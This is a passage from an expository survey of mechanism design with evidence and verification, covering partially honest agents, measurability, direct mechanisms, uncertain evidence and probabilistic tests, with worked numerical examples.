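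Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, study agents who tell the truth unless lying would get them a better outcome. With three or more agents, one such agent is enough for the designer to implement any rule that satisfies no veto power, and the designer need not know who it is. Their mechanism is simpler than Kartik and Tercieux's because it ignores a lone dissenter. If all agents but one report the same state and a desired outcome for that state, the mechanism selects that outcome. Otherwise, the agent who announces the highest number chooses the outcome. If all the agents are telling the same lie, an honest agent can therefore switch to the truth without changing the outcome. The result holds even if one particular agent is honest only with some tiny probability.

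The two-agent case is harder, even if both agents are honest in this sense. Suppose the designer accepts either agent's favourite outcome and wants each to be possible in equilibrium. The first agent ranks a first and b last, and the second does the reverse. In the equilibrium that gives b, any deviation by the first agent must still give b, because they would prefer any other outcome. Likewise, in the equilibrium that gives a, any deviation by the second agent must still give a. But if the first agent plays their strategy from the equilibrium that gives a, and the second plays theirs from the equilibrium that gives b, the outcome would have to be both a and b. An outcome that both agents consider worse than anything the designer wants would solve this problem.

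Dutta and Sen still use the contest over numbers in these results, except when there are at least three agents, all are partially honest, and the designer can take things away from some agents without affecting others, as when people trade private goods. In that case, if all agents report the same state, they get the outcome for that state. If one agent dissents, the dissenter gets the same as if they had agreed, and the others get nothing. If there is more disagreement, nobody gets anything. Agents' reports therefore never affect what they themselves receive, so partially honest agents prefer to tell the truth whatever the others say.

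In *Role of honesty in full implementation*, Matsushima (2008) finds that a small dislike of lying also removes unwanted equilibria when agents have private information. A companion paper from the same year covers complete information with three or more agents. These mechanisms use lotteries and small fines instead of the contest. They need stronger assumptions about honesty than Dutta and Sen's first result, which requires only one honest agent and makes no assumption about attitudes to risk.

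In *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013) need only two agents, one of whom dislikes lying. Consider a plaintiff and a defendant who both know whether the harm was 20 or 80. The court asks both of them, and the defendant pays the plaintiff the amount the defendant names. If their answers differ, the defendant also pays a fine of 100 to an outsider. Suppose the harm was 80 and the plaintiff values honesty at 1. The table gives the defendant's payoff first.

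| | Plaintiff says 80 | Plaintiff says 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant says 80 | −80, 81 | −180, 80 |
| Defendant says 20 | −120, 21 | −20, 20 |

The plaintiff's answer does not affect how much money they receive, so they are better off telling the truth whatever the defendant does. The defendant can work this out and does best to say 80 as well. Kartik and colleagues prove that this works for any social choice function if the designer can punish one agent severely enough without affecting another who prefers honesty. Dutta and Sen had conjectured that a similar condition would not be enough with two agents, but this result shows that it is.

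The reasoning takes only two steps and rules out any other equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. But it depends on the plaintiff answering without trying to influence the defendant. If the harm was 20 and the plaintiff could commit publicly to saying 80, the defendant would rather pay 80 than pay 20 and the fine. The plaintiff would gain 60, more than enough to outweigh a slight dislike of lying.

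The designer must also ask about something the agent minds lying about. Kartik and colleagues point out that people may care about reporting their own preferences truthfully but not everyone else's, and a question about the whole state covers both. The wording of the question can matter too. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Velez and two co-authors, 2026) reports an experiment in which a mechanism for a principal and a worker had one equilibrium that the designer wanted and another that was best for the worker. When the messages made it explicit that misreporting was a lie, play shifted towards truthful reports and the designer earned more.

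## Full implementation with transfers: measurability and direct mechanisms

In Kartik and Tercieux's mechanism, the designer can get an agent to disprove a false claim only by offering an outcome that the agent likes better. Money makes this easy because adding a dollar makes any outcome more attractive. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) shows that a designer who can use transfers needs only slight differences in evidence and almost no knowledge of what the agents want.

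### Measurability

As before, all agents know the state and the designer does not. Let E_i(s) be the set of evidence that agent i can present in state s. A social choice function f satisfies measurability if, for every pair of states s and s′,

if E_i(s) = E_i(s′) for every agent i, then f(s) = f(s′).

So if the designer wants different outcomes in two states, at least one agent must have different evidence in them. It can be any agent, and the evidence need not prove both states. In the coin example, the man can prove a find but not the lack of one, which is enough for a measurable rule to assign different outcomes to the two cases.

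Measurability is necessary when preferences are the same in every state. If two states s and s′ also have the same evidence, any mechanism gives the agents the same game, with the same equilibria, in both. A mechanism that fully implements f must produce f(s) in every equilibrium in s and f(s′) in every equilibrium in s′, so f(s) = f(s′). This argument applies to any number of rounds, any kind of equilibrium and any transfers. It fails only if preferences differ between the states, because the designer may then be able to use a preference reversal instead of evidence.

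### A small reward for proof

Ben-Porath and Lipman divide an outcome into a decision and a set of transfers. Each agent's payoff is the value of the decision to them plus the transfer they receive. The decision may include payments, such as damages, so "transfers" means only the extra payments the mechanism uses to enforce the rule. They prove that, with at least three agents and normal evidence, the designer can implement every measurable rule in Nash equilibrium, whatever the agents' preferences, using arbitrarily small transfers.

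Suppose three members of a commission know whether a town most needs a bridge, a school or a clinic. Ann has a document that exists only if the town most needs the bridge, Ben has one that exists only if it most needs the school, and Cara has no evidence. Each member may favour any of the projects for private reasons. The designer asks each member to name a state (the project the town most needs), present evidence, request a project and write down a whole number.

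- If all three name the same state and present everything they would have in it, the designer funds the project for that state.
- If only two of them do this, the designer still funds that project. If the third member's evidence disproves the state they named, each of them pays the third member 50 cents.
- In all other cases, whoever wrote the highest number chooses the project and receives 50 cents from each of the others.

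Honest agreement is an equilibrium because nobody can disprove the truth. If all three say "clinic" when the town needs the bridge, Ann can earn a dollar by showing her document, so this is not an equilibrium. They also cannot all falsely support "bridge" or "school", since Ann or Ben would lack the necessary document. Disagreement is not an equilibrium either, because someone could always gain by starting the contest over numbers or outbidding its winner.

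A dollar is enough because the designer funds the clinic even after Ann has disproved the need for it. However much she wants the clinic, she does not lose it by exposing the lie. With such a reward, Alice in the energy example could prove state 1 and still get her gas. The designer does not need to correct the decision after a disproof, because the reward ensures that the false agreement is never an equilibrium.

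For the same reason, nobody pays anything in equilibrium. Payments follow only from disputes, and every equilibrium is an agreement that nobody disputes. Avoiding payments is also part of the designer's goal, since an additional payment would change the outcome the rule prescribes.

### Taking turns

The contest over numbers is open to the objection described earlier. Ben-Porath and Lipman's second mechanism avoids that objection, works with two agents and does not require normality, but it needs large fines and a bound on how much any agent would pay to change the decision.

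Suppose that Ann has a document that exists only in state 1, Ben has no evidence, and neither would pay more than $10 to change the decision. Ann first names a state, and the designer makes the decision for that state whatever happens next. Ben then accepts or challenges her claim. If he accepts, nobody pays. If he challenges it, Ann has a chance to show her document, and the payments are as follows.

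| | Ann named state 1 | Ann named state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann shows the document | Ann pays 11, Ben pays 11 | Ann pays 11, Ben receives 11 |
| Ann shows nothing | Ann pays 12, Ben pays 11 less than nothing: he receives 11 | Ann pays 12, Ben pays 11 |

Solving the game backwards gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every agent's plan is the best one from each point onwards. At the last step, Ann shows the document whenever she has it, because this saves her $1. A challenge therefore earns Ben $11 if her claim is false and costs him $11 if it is true, so he challenges only false claims. A lie would cost Ann at least $11 and gain her at most $10, so she tells the truth and Ben accepts.

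With more agents and states, each agent in turn names a state, and the next agent can challenge by naming another. An agent avoids a challenge only by naming a state in which they would have the evidence they actually have. The unchallenged claims therefore reveal everyone's evidence, and measurability ensures that only one decision fits it. The design adapts a 1988 mechanism by John Moore and Rafael Repullo, in which a challenged agent reveals the state by choosing between two outcomes. Their mechanism requires preferences to change with the state, whereas this one uses a document to settle the challenge.

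Normality is unnecessary because the agent hears the challenge before choosing which evidence to present.

If Ben challenges a true claim, both he and Ann pay, so the money has to go to someone else, such as a third agent. When the decision is how to divide goods, the designer may not need money, since it can move goods from one agent to another instead. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that this works for any measurable rule that gives every agent at least some minimum amount of a divisible good.

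### What the designer needs to know

In the commission, the designer relies only on the members preferring more money to less. In the game with turns, the designer must also know how large the fines need to be. Neither mechanism depends on which projects the members favour or how their preferences relate to the state. The members also do not need to know one another's preferences or share the same beliefs about them.

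Ben-Porath and Lipman note that with normal evidence, the designer does not even need to know who holds which documents, as long as someone's evidence differs between any two states that call for different outcomes. Their results also hold when agents can forge evidence, provided forgery always costs more than some positive amount, because the designer can make the reward for presenting evidence smaller than that amount.

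A designer who relies on preferences generally needs to know more about them. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (Nakamura, 2026) studies a problem without evidence in which no single mechanism meets the designer's goals. It finds that knowing bounds on the agents' total possible gain can be enough to overcome this.

### Three kinds of lie

The direct mechanism in *Direct Implementation with Evidence* avoids both the contest over numbers and the sequence of moves. If evidence is normal and the designer knows a bound on the value of the decision, the mechanism implements every measurable rule, even when agents may choose their messages at random.

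How the mechanism handles a lie depends on who can refute it. In the paper's example, a government must decide on a building project that threatens the environment. It wants to approve the project if the threat is low, shrink it if the threat is medium and scrap it if the threat is high. A building firm always wants the largest project, and an environmental organisation always wants the smallest. The firm and the organisation both know the threat level.

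| Threat | Firm's best evidence | Organisation's best evidence | Desired decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | none | none | approve |
| Medium | a survey that rules out "low" | none | shrink |
| High | proof of "high" | proof of "high" | scrap |

Suppose the threat is medium. If the organisation says "low", the firm can refute it with the survey, so the paper calls this lie other-refutable. If the firm says "low", only the firm has the evidence to refute it, so the lie is self-refutable. If either says "high", the lie is nonrefutable because nobody can refute it, but nobody can support it with the proof that would exist if the threat were high.

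The government follows the firm's claim about the threat and uses four payments to keep both parties honest. Assume changing the decision is worth less than $1 to either of them.

- **Refutation:** an agent whose claim the other refutes pays the other $5. If they refute each other, the payments cancel.
- **Support:** an agent pays $2 if anyone fails to present all the evidence they would have in the state that the agent named.
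- **Agreement:** an agent pays $1 if the two claims imply different evidence for that agent.
- **Disclosure:** if anyone fails to support either claim fully, each agent pays a third of a dollar for every state that their own evidence leaves possible.

The table shows what each lie costs when the threat is medium, the other party names it correctly, and the firm shows its survey.

| Lie | Refutation | Support | Agreement | Disclosure | Total |
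|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation says "low" | $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| Organisation says "high" | 0 | $2 | $1 | $1 | $4 |
| Firm says "high" | 0 | $2 | $1 | $0.67 | $3.67 |
| Firm says "low" | 0 | 0 | $1 | 0 | $1 |

The proof eliminates the lies in order, without assuming that the other party is honest. If there is any chance that the organisation will say "low", the firm does best to show its survey, because this may earn $5 and extra evidence never increases its payments. The organisation would therefore lose $5 by saying "low", more than it could save in any other way.

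Next, suppose both parties say "high". Neither has the proof, so each pays $2 for lack of support. The firm has a reason to show its survey, because doing so reduces its disclosure payment from $1 to 67 cents. The organisation can then switch to "medium", which the survey supports. It saves $2 but pays $1 for disagreeing, so its total falls from $3 to $2. If the firm had withheld the survey, "medium" would also have lacked support, and switching would not have saved the $2.

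The organisation's only remaining option is to tell the truth. If the firm says "low" and hides its survey, the organisation's claim lacks support, so the firm has to make the disclosure payment. The firm does better to show the survey, but it must pay $1 because its claim of "low" implies that it has no survey, while the organisation's claim of "medium" implies that it has one. This is more than the larger project is worth to the firm, so the firm tells the truth.

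The government does not fine a firm for saying "low" while presenting a survey that refutes this claim. Such a fine would encourage the firm to hide the survey, which the government needs in order to check the claims. Fines remove an unwanted equilibrium only if someone can avoid them by changing their message, so the mechanism has to elicit the evidence that lets them do so by telling the truth.

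The same mechanism works with larger payments when presenting evidence is costly, even if the designer knows only an upper limit on the cost. Suppose that showing the survey costs the firm $1. If the organisation says "low" one time in ten, a $5 reward is worth only 50 cents on average, so the firm does not show the survey. A larger reward makes the lie rare but does not eliminate it at this step. Once lies are rare enough, everyone presents all their evidence to receive the disclosure payment, which makes the remaining lies unprofitable. Agents bear the cost of presenting evidence in these equilibria, which Kartik and Tercieux's definition of implementation does not allow.

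### Large fines, side deals and doubts

The direct mechanism can fail if the designer underestimates what a decision is worth. If the full project is worth $3 more to the firm than the smaller one, the firm will say "low", pay $1 and build the full project. The government can multiply all payments by four, but a firm with little money may be unable to pay.

With at least three agents, the designer can use lotteries to make the transfers arbitrarily small. The designer gives the direct mechanism only a small chance of determining the decision and reduces its payments in proportion. The agents also name the state in many further rounds, each with a small chance of determining the decision. Whoever first departs from the state they all agreed on pays a small fine. Because each round has so little effect on the decision, the fine is enough to deter any agent from being the first to lie.

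Two agents may need larger transfers. Ben-Porath and Lipman give an example in which Ann can prove state 1 but prefers the decision for state 2, while Ben has no evidence and prefers the decision for state 1. Suppose each values their preferred decision at $10 and the other at nothing. No mechanism can then implement the rule if all transfers are below $5. In state 2, Ben must be unable to get his preferred decision with a probability of one half or more, or he would do so. Ann's strategy in state 2 therefore gets her preferred decision more than half the time, whatever Ben does. In state 1, she can hide her evidence and use the same strategy. This is worth more than $5 to her before transfers, so she is better off than she would be with the right decision.

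Side deals are a more serious threat, because Nash equilibrium does not rule them out. If all three commission members want the clinic and can enforce promises to one another, the other two could promise Ann slightly more than the dollar she would earn by showing her document. Small transfers keep the mechanism cheap to run, but they also reduce the bribe needed to keep Ann silent.

Two agents might also renegotiate to avoid a fine that goes to an outsider. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* determines when a rule survives this, whatever the agents' preferences. For every two states with different outcomes, one of the following must hold:

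- one agent can refute each of the states when the other is true; or
- both agents can refute the same one of the two states when the other is true, and neither can do the reverse.

The government's rule fails this test. Only the firm can refute "low" when the threat is medium, and nobody can refute "medium" when the threat is low. The second condition holds for medium and high threats, since both parties can prove that a threat is high. For a contract meant to reward a seller for investing, it is enough that the buyer can prove whether or not the seller invested. Particular contracts may need less evidence, as Bull and Watson's results on payments show, but those results depend on the parties' preferences.

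All these mechanisms also assume that the agents know the state for certain. Mechanisms in which agents move in turn can be fragile without this assumption, because subgame-perfect equilibrium may not survive even slight doubts about the state. This is one reason to prefer a mechanism in which all agents move at once.

### Not knowing what others can prove

*Bayesian implementation with verifiable information* (Peralta, 2019) studies full implementation when agents have private information. A direct mechanism that asks for evidence can fully implement a rule if and only if the rule is incentive compatible and satisfies evidence distinguishability. However, direct mechanisms gain little from the evidence. If a rule satisfies evidence distinguishability and would be incentive compatible even without evidence, it also satisfies Bayesian monotonicity, the private-information counterpart of Maskin's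 condition, at every joint misreport that the evidence permits and that leads to a wrong outcome. Because this requirement is demanding, Peralta concludes that designers need indirect mechanisms to exploit evidence in such cases.

*Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* still assumes that agents know the state, but makes them unsure what others can prove. In its main example, a plaintiff and a defendant know whether damages are low, medium or high. The plaintiff may have a document that rules out low damages. She has it with probability 0.6 if damages are medium, 0.4 if they are high and 0 if they are low.

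The probabilities differ in every state, but the court cannot reliably award more for high damages than for medium ones. If damages are medium, the plaintiff can claim that they are high and withhold the document one time in three when she has it. She then shows it with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the same as if damages were high. The paper calls this a perfect deception. In general, a perfect deception from state s to state s′ exists if every agent can withhold evidence in s so that each possible set of evidence appears as often as it would under full disclosure in s′.

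No Perfect Deceptions requires that f(s) = f(s′) whenever there is a perfect deception from s to s′ and no evidence that agents might have in s can refute s′. The condition is necessary because agents in s could otherwise behave as they would in s′, and none would gain by deviating. The paper proves it is also sufficient when the agents' evidence is independent given the state and the designer knows a bound on the value of the decision.

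A slight change to the example shows how the court can succeed. Suppose that when damages are high, the plaintiff has a one-in-ten chance of also having a document that exists in no other state. If she claims high damages, the court can offer the defendant a bet that pays him $1 if she does not show this document and costs him $10 if she does. If damages are high and she discloses everything, he loses 10 cents on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10). If they are medium, she cannot have the document, so he wins $1 for certain. He therefore takes the bet only when her claim is false, even though no document can refute it.

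The mechanism also needs to learn how likely each agent is to have each set of evidence. It asks each agent to name a state, which serves as a forecast of a neighbour's evidence, and pays them according to a scoring rule. If an agent forecasts probability q(E) for each set of evidence E, and the neighbour presents E, the score is

2q(E) − Σ q(E′)²,

where the sum covers every possible set E′. The average score is highest when the forecast is correct. If the true probability of a document is 0.6, for example, a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.52 on average and a forecast of 0.4 scores 0.44.

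The neighbour also names a state, which implies a forecast of their own evidence. The designer subtracts that forecast's score from the agent's payment, and fines the neighbour if the two forecasts differ. If the forecasts agree, the scores cancel and nobody pays anything. This check works only if the neighbour presents all their evidence, so the mechanism rewards disclosure whenever the claims conflict, someone takes a bet, or an agent predicts a refutation.

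Predictions also avoid the need for large fines. If a lie is worth $1 and refuting evidence turns up one time in ten, a fine that applies only after a refutation must be about $10 to deter it. In this mechanism, the prediction that evidence might turn up is enough to trigger the reward for disclosure, and the predictions then expose the lie. The largest transfer only needs to be slightly more than the decision is worth. The paper presents the mechanism to show what is possible, not as a practical procedure.

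The results extend to agents who are unsure of the state, under a more general version of the condition. If what the other agents know always determines what any one agent knows, the designer can still achieve the desired outcomes exactly, without transfers in equilibrium. If the others' knowledge determines it only with high probability, the designer can achieve those outcomes exactly with transfers that are small on average.

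## Lies that are caught only with some probability

Bets and predictions can make up for evidence that is only sometimes available, but they require several agents who know something about one another. With a single agent, the designer may have only the agent's claim and a check that sometimes misses a lie. For example, an identity-checking service may accept someone who falsely claims to be a student, and an insurer may pay a false claim.

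*Mechanism Design: from Partial to Probabilistic Verification* (Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, 2012) adds such checks to Green and Laffont's model. Any type can make any claim, but the designer detects a lie with probability d, which can depend on the true type and the claim. In one example, a machine's owner misstates its speed. Suppose the owner says a job will take 10 hours, and the designer looks once, at a random moment between hours 6 and 14, to see whether the machine is running. If the job takes 8 hours, the designer catches the lie by looking between hours 8 and 10, which happens with probability one quarter. If it takes 5 hours, the probability of catching the lie is one half.

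In this model, liars keep the outcome that their claim brings, even if the designer detects the lie. But they lose any payment attached to the claim and may have to pay a fine F. If type t claims to be t′, its average payoff is

u(f(t′), t) + (1 − d) × p(t′) − d × F.

Honest agents always receive their payment and never pay the fine.

### Why any risk is enough if punishment is unlimited

As with rare audits, a larger fine can make up for a lower chance of detection. If a lie is worth 10 more than honesty, the agent stays honest when the probability of detection d times the fine F is at least 10. With no limit on fines, any positive probability of detection deters the lie as well as certain detection would.

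The designer can achieve the same thing without fines by paying agents and withholding the payment from liars it catches. Suppose there are two types, and each would gain 6 by getting the other's outcome. If lies are undetectable, no payments can keep both types honest, because the two lies form a loop with a total gain of 12. Suppose instead that the designer catches each lie with probability d and pays P to everyone it doesn't catch lying. Honesty is best if P ≥ 6 + (1 − d) × P, or P ≥ 6/d, so a large enough payment works for any d above zero. The minimum payment is 6 if detection is certain, 12 if it happens half the time and 60 if it happens one time in ten.

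Caragiannis and colleagues prove in general that payments can make truthful reporting optimal if and only if no loop of undetectable lies brings a total gain. With infinitely many types, they also assume that values are bounded and that the positive detection probabilities do not come arbitrarily close to zero. If every lie has some chance of being caught, there are no such loops, and the designer can implement any rule.

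*Testing in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Nalebuff and Scharfstein, 1987) generalised a result by James Mirrlees on infinite fines and applied it to tests of workers in a labour market. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2018) extends the use of fines and random checks to mechanisms in which honesty is obviously best, meaning that the worst an agent can expect from honesty is at least as good as the best they can expect from a lie. If values are bounded and fines can be large enough, such a mechanism exists for every rule. The average number of agents it checks does not grow with the number who take part.

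### Small lies that nobody can detect

A check that exposes every large lie but no small ones can be useless. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if at least three candidates can win, the only voting rule that never rewards a lie is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when voters can misreport their rankings only by swapping one pair of neighbouring candidates.

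To see why, suppose that no single swap ever benefits a voter. Any swap that changes the winner must then exchange the old winner with a new one ranked below it, since otherwise the voter would gain by making the swap or by reversing it. A voter can turn their true ranking into any other through a series of such swaps. Because the series never needs to swap the same pair twice, each new winner is below the previous one in the true ranking. So if a large lie changes the winner, it elects someone the voter likes less. A rule that deters small lies deters large ones too, and being able to detect large lies doesn't help the designer.

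They report a similar result for problems with payments. If the possible types form a convex set, so that every point between two types is also a type, detecting all but the tiniest lies does not let truthful mechanisms implement any additional rules. Even a slight chance of catching the tiniest lies would change this, because the designer could then deter them with large payments.

Such payments can be expensive, so Caragiannis and colleagues also look for the cheapest ones that leave no agent with a negative payoff. For truthful mechanisms with finitely many types, one payment schedule is cheapest for every type at once, and a fast algorithm finds it. Such a schedule exists because if two schedules both keep agents honest, so does the schedule with the lower of the two payments for each type. If agents may lie in equilibrium, finding the cheapest mechanism is NP-hard, even when each type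 has at most two possible lies. The same proof shows that with two possible lies per type, it is also hard to tell whether a rule can be implemented without payments, a case Auletta and colleagues had left open.

### When punishment is limited

Consider again an agent who gets 4 from honesty and 10 from a successful lie. If a failed lie brings w, honesty is best when the liar's chance of success is at most

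(4 − w)/(10 − w).

With w = 0, this is 40 percent. It rises to 90 percent if the designer can reduce the agent's payoff to −50, and to 99 percent at −590. Under any fixed limit on punishment, the designer cannot deter lies that succeed often enough.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, give the example of a home exam in which students report their own scores. The teacher can retest a tiny share ε of them and give any student whose report was false a grade of −2/ε. Everyone then reports honestly, and the teacher hardly has to retest anyone. But if grades cannot fall below zero and some students deserve zero, those students lose nothing by lying and will claim a higher score if there is any chance of getting away with it. A teacher who wants to give every honest student exactly the right grade must then retest everyone who claims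 more than zero.

### A test that anyone can fail

If punishment is limited, it matters how well a test separates honest agents from liars. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) therefore makes the choice of test part of the mechanism. The agent reports a type, and the designer uses the report to choose one of the available tests. The agent sees the test and privately decides whether to try. An agent of type t who tries passes test τ with probability π(τ|t), while one who does not try always fails. The designer sees only whether the agent passed, and then chooses the outcome.

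The agent can fail on purpose by leaving a question blank or withholding a document. Ball and Kattwinkel cite Myerson's example of a piano test, in which a good pianist can play badly but a bad one cannot play well.

Failing on purpose limits the designer just as hiding the coin does. If type 1 can always pass a certain test and type 2 never can, the designer can give a prize to type 1 alone but not to type 2 alone, because type 1 can fail on purpose. If agents could not do this, any test that could identify one type could identify the other equally well, because "pass" and "fail" would be interchangeable labels. The designer could also reward type 2 alone if it could see who had not tried, because it could then refuse them the prize.

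The revelation principle holds in this model, so the designer needs to consider only mechanisms in which agents report their types truthfully and try on every test. If some other mechanism relies on an agent failing on purpose, the designer can ask the agent to try and then treat a pass as a failure. This gives liars no new opportunities, because any agent could already fail on purpose.

### Choosing the test

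Suppose a seller can check whether a buyer is a student in two ways. Students pass test A with probability 0.9 and test B with probability 0.6. Other people pass each test with probability 0.3. Test A looks better, and it can replace test B even in a mechanism that relies on students failing 40 percent of the time. The seller counts only two-thirds of the passes on test A, chosen at random. Students then get a counted pass with probability 0.6, as with test B, and other people get one with probability 0.2 instead of 0.3.

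Ball and Kattwinkel use such conversions to compare tests. Test τ is more discerning for type t than test ψ if there are two probabilities k₁ and k₀, with k₁ ≥ k₀, such that

π(τ|t) × k₁ + (1 − π(τ|t)) × k₀ = π(ψ|t)

and, for every other type t′,

π(τ|t′) × k₁ + (1 − π(τ|t′)) × k₀ ≤ π(ψ|t′).

The designer counts a pass on τ as a pass on ψ with probability k₁, and a failure on τ as a pass on ψ with probability k₀. This conversion leaves type t's chance of passing ψ unchanged and does not improve anyone else's. In the example, k₁ is 2/3 and k₀ is 0. No conversion works in the opposite direction. To raise students' chances from 0.6 to 0.9, the seller would have to count every pass on test B and three-quarters of the failures as passes, and others would then be counted as passing more than 80 percent of the time.

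The replacement theorem states that if a mechanism works when it gives type t the test ψ, the designer can give type t any more discerning test τ instead and still implement the same rule. The designer converts the result of τ into a counted pass or fail, then treats it as the old mechanism would treat a result of ψ. Type t has the same chance of a counted pass as before. Anyone else who claims to be t has no better chance than before, and could have had the same chance in the old mechanism by sometimes failing ψ on purpose, so lying is no more attractive than before. Failing τ on purpose does not help, because a fail is no more likely than a pass to be converted into a counted pass (k₀ ≤ k₁).

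This comparison differs from David Blackwell's standard ranking of experiments, which measures how much information the results contain. A test that type t always fails and everyone else can pass is perfectly informative if everyone tries. But type t cannot use it to prove who they are, since the others can fail on purpose.

If each type has one test that is more discerning than all the others, the designer can use that test for every rule. Such a test is the counterpart of maximal evidence, and with error-free documents the two are the same. If a type has no such test, the designer may have to use different tests for different rules, or pick one at random, as with requests for documents. The replacement theorem extends to tests with many possible scores, provided that agents can lower their score but not raise it. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition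 of/stochastic evidence*, study agents who choose among random signals, and show that in Ball and Kattwinkel's setting their way of ranking signals is equivalent to ranking tests by how discerning they are.

### When one rate summarises all the tests

If every type has a most discerning test, the designer needs only the authentication rate α(t′|t) for each pair of types. This is the probability that type t passes the test attached to the claim "t′". These rates determine the average payoff from every lie once the designer has chosen what happens after a pass and after a failure for each claim.

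Caragiannis and colleagues take such rates as given. But a table of rates may not describe everything the designer can do, because it assigns one test to each claim, and that may be the wrong test for some rules. Ball and Kattwinkel find a condition that rules this out. Suppose that each type passes its own test at least as often as any other type does, and at least as often as it passes any other test. The rates then come from most discerning tests if and only if, for all types A, B and C,

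α(C|B) × α(B|A) ≤ α(C|A) × α(B|B).

If honest agents always pass, α(B|B) is 1. The condition then requires A's chance of passing as C to be at least the product of A's chance of passing as B and B's chance of passing as C. Suppose the designer has been using C's test to check claims to be B, and switches to B's test. To keep B's chance of success the same, the designer accepts each pass with probability α(C|B). Type A now succeeds with probability α(C|B) × α(B|A), which must not exceed A's chance on the old test, α(C|A).

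If all the rates are 0 or 1, the condition becomes the nested range condition. If A always passes as B and B always passes as C, the left side is 1, so A must always pass as C too.

Now suppose type 1 passes as type 2 with probability 0.8, and type 2 passes as type 3 with probability 0.8, but type 1 passes as type 3 with probability 0.5. Each type always passes its own test, and no other lie succeeds. The condition fails because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is more than 0.5.

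This failure can prevent the designer from carrying out a feasible rule. Suppose everyone wants a prize, and the designer wants to give it to type 1 with probability 0.5, to type 2 with probability 0.8 and to type 3 with probability 1. The table shows each type's chance of winning if it claims to be type 2.

| True type | Chance the designer intends | Claims "2" and takes the test for 2 | Claims "2" and takes the test for 3 |
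|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If people who claim "2" take the test for type 2, the designer must give the prize to 80 percent of those who pass. Type 1 can then win with probability 0.64 by lying, so it lies. If people who claim "2" take the test for type 3 instead, and everyone who passes wins, type 2 still wins with probability 0.8, but type 1 gains nothing by lying. Type 3 takes the same test and always wins. A designer who insisted on giving each type its own test would wrongly conclude that the rule is impossible to implement. If type 1 could pass as type 3 with probability at least 0.64, the condition would hold and the test for type 2 would be good enough.

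The condition holds, for example, when each type has its own document and the designer fails to notice a wrong document with some fixed probability. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) studies a similar chance of detection in a game where an informed sender advises a receiver whose interests partly match the sender's. The receiver can learn everything the sender knows in equilibrium, even if the probability of detecting a lie is below one half.

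In the other, types that are further apart are easier to distinguish, and the rate is e^(−D), where D is the distance between two types. The condition then holds because the direct distance from A to C is never greater than the distance by way of B. Creative accounting with a sharp limit violated the nested range condition, but one rate is enough if a firm's chance of success falls gradually in this way as it exaggerates more.

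### Selling to buyers who may misstate their value

Ball and Kattwinkel apply these rates to a seller who charges different prices to different groups of buyers, such as students and other adults. They make the simplifying assumption that buyers in the same group value the good equally, which is often untrue.

Suppose a buyer has value v for a single item that costs the seller nothing. The buyer claims some value, takes a test and, after passing, may buy at the price for that claim. A buyer who fails gets nothing and pays nothing. A buyer with value v passes as one with value x with probability

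α(x|v) = e^(−λ|v − x|),

where λ measures the precision of the test. With λ = 2, a buyer can understate their value by 0.1 and pass 82 percent of the time, or understate it by 0.5 and pass 37 percent of the time.

Let q(v) be the probability that a buyer with value v gets the item, and let U(v) be the buyer's gain, which is the value of what they get minus what they pay. Suppose the buyer claims a slightly lower value, v − ε. If they pass, they gain what that other buyer would gain, plus ε × q(v − ε) because they value the item more. They pass with probability e^(−λε), which is about 1 − λε for small ε. To deter the lie, the seller must let the buyer's gain rise with v at a rate of at least

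q(v) − λ × U(v).

Without a test, the rate would be q(v). The test reduces it because a buyer who lies risks losing the gain that honesty would have brought. The smallest gains that satisfy this requirement are

U(v) = ∫ e^(−λ(v − x)) × q(x) dx,

where the integral runs over all values x below v. Selling to buyers with value x therefore forces the seller to leave more money to every buyer with a higher value. Without a test, this cost has a weight of 1 for each of those buyers. With a test, the weight is α(x|v), the probability that the buyer with the higher value could pass as the one with the lower value.

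The virtual value of a buyer is the extra revenue from selling to that buyer after subtracting this cost. If h(v) is the density of buyers with value v, the virtual value is

φ(v) = v − (1/h(v)) × ∫ e^(−λ(x − v)) × h(x) dx,

where the integral now runs over all values x above v. If φ rises with v, the seller does best to serve every buyer for whom it is at least as large as the cost of producing the item.

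Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The formula becomes

φ(v) = v − (1 − e^(−λ(1 − v)))/λ.

With λ = 2, this is zero at v₀ ≈ 0.36, so the seller serves everyone with a value above 0.36. The price for a buyer with value v is

v − (1 − e^(−2(v − v₀)))/2.

The price starts at 0.36 and rises to about 0.41 at a value of 0.6, 0.51 at 0.8 and 0.64 at 1. A buyer with value 1 gains 0.36 by reporting honestly. If they claimed a value of 0.6, they would pay 0.23 less, but they would pass only 45 percent of the time, so their average gain would be about 0.27.

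The table shows what happens as the test becomes more precise. The last two columns are averages over all buyers, including those the seller does not serve.

| Precision λ | Lowest value served | Price at value 1 | Seller's revenue | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.080 |
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

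When λ is zero, every lie succeeds and φ(v) is Myerson's original virtual value, 2v − 1 in this example. The seller charges everyone 0.5. As λ grows without bound, φ(v) approaches v. In the limit, the seller serves everybody and charges each buyer their full value, which economists call full surplus extraction.

Better tests can benefit buyers. With λ = 2, buyers gain more on average than without a test, because the seller serves people whom a single price of 0.5 would exclude. Buyers with values between 0.36 and about 0.79 are better off, while those with higher values pay more than they would without a test.

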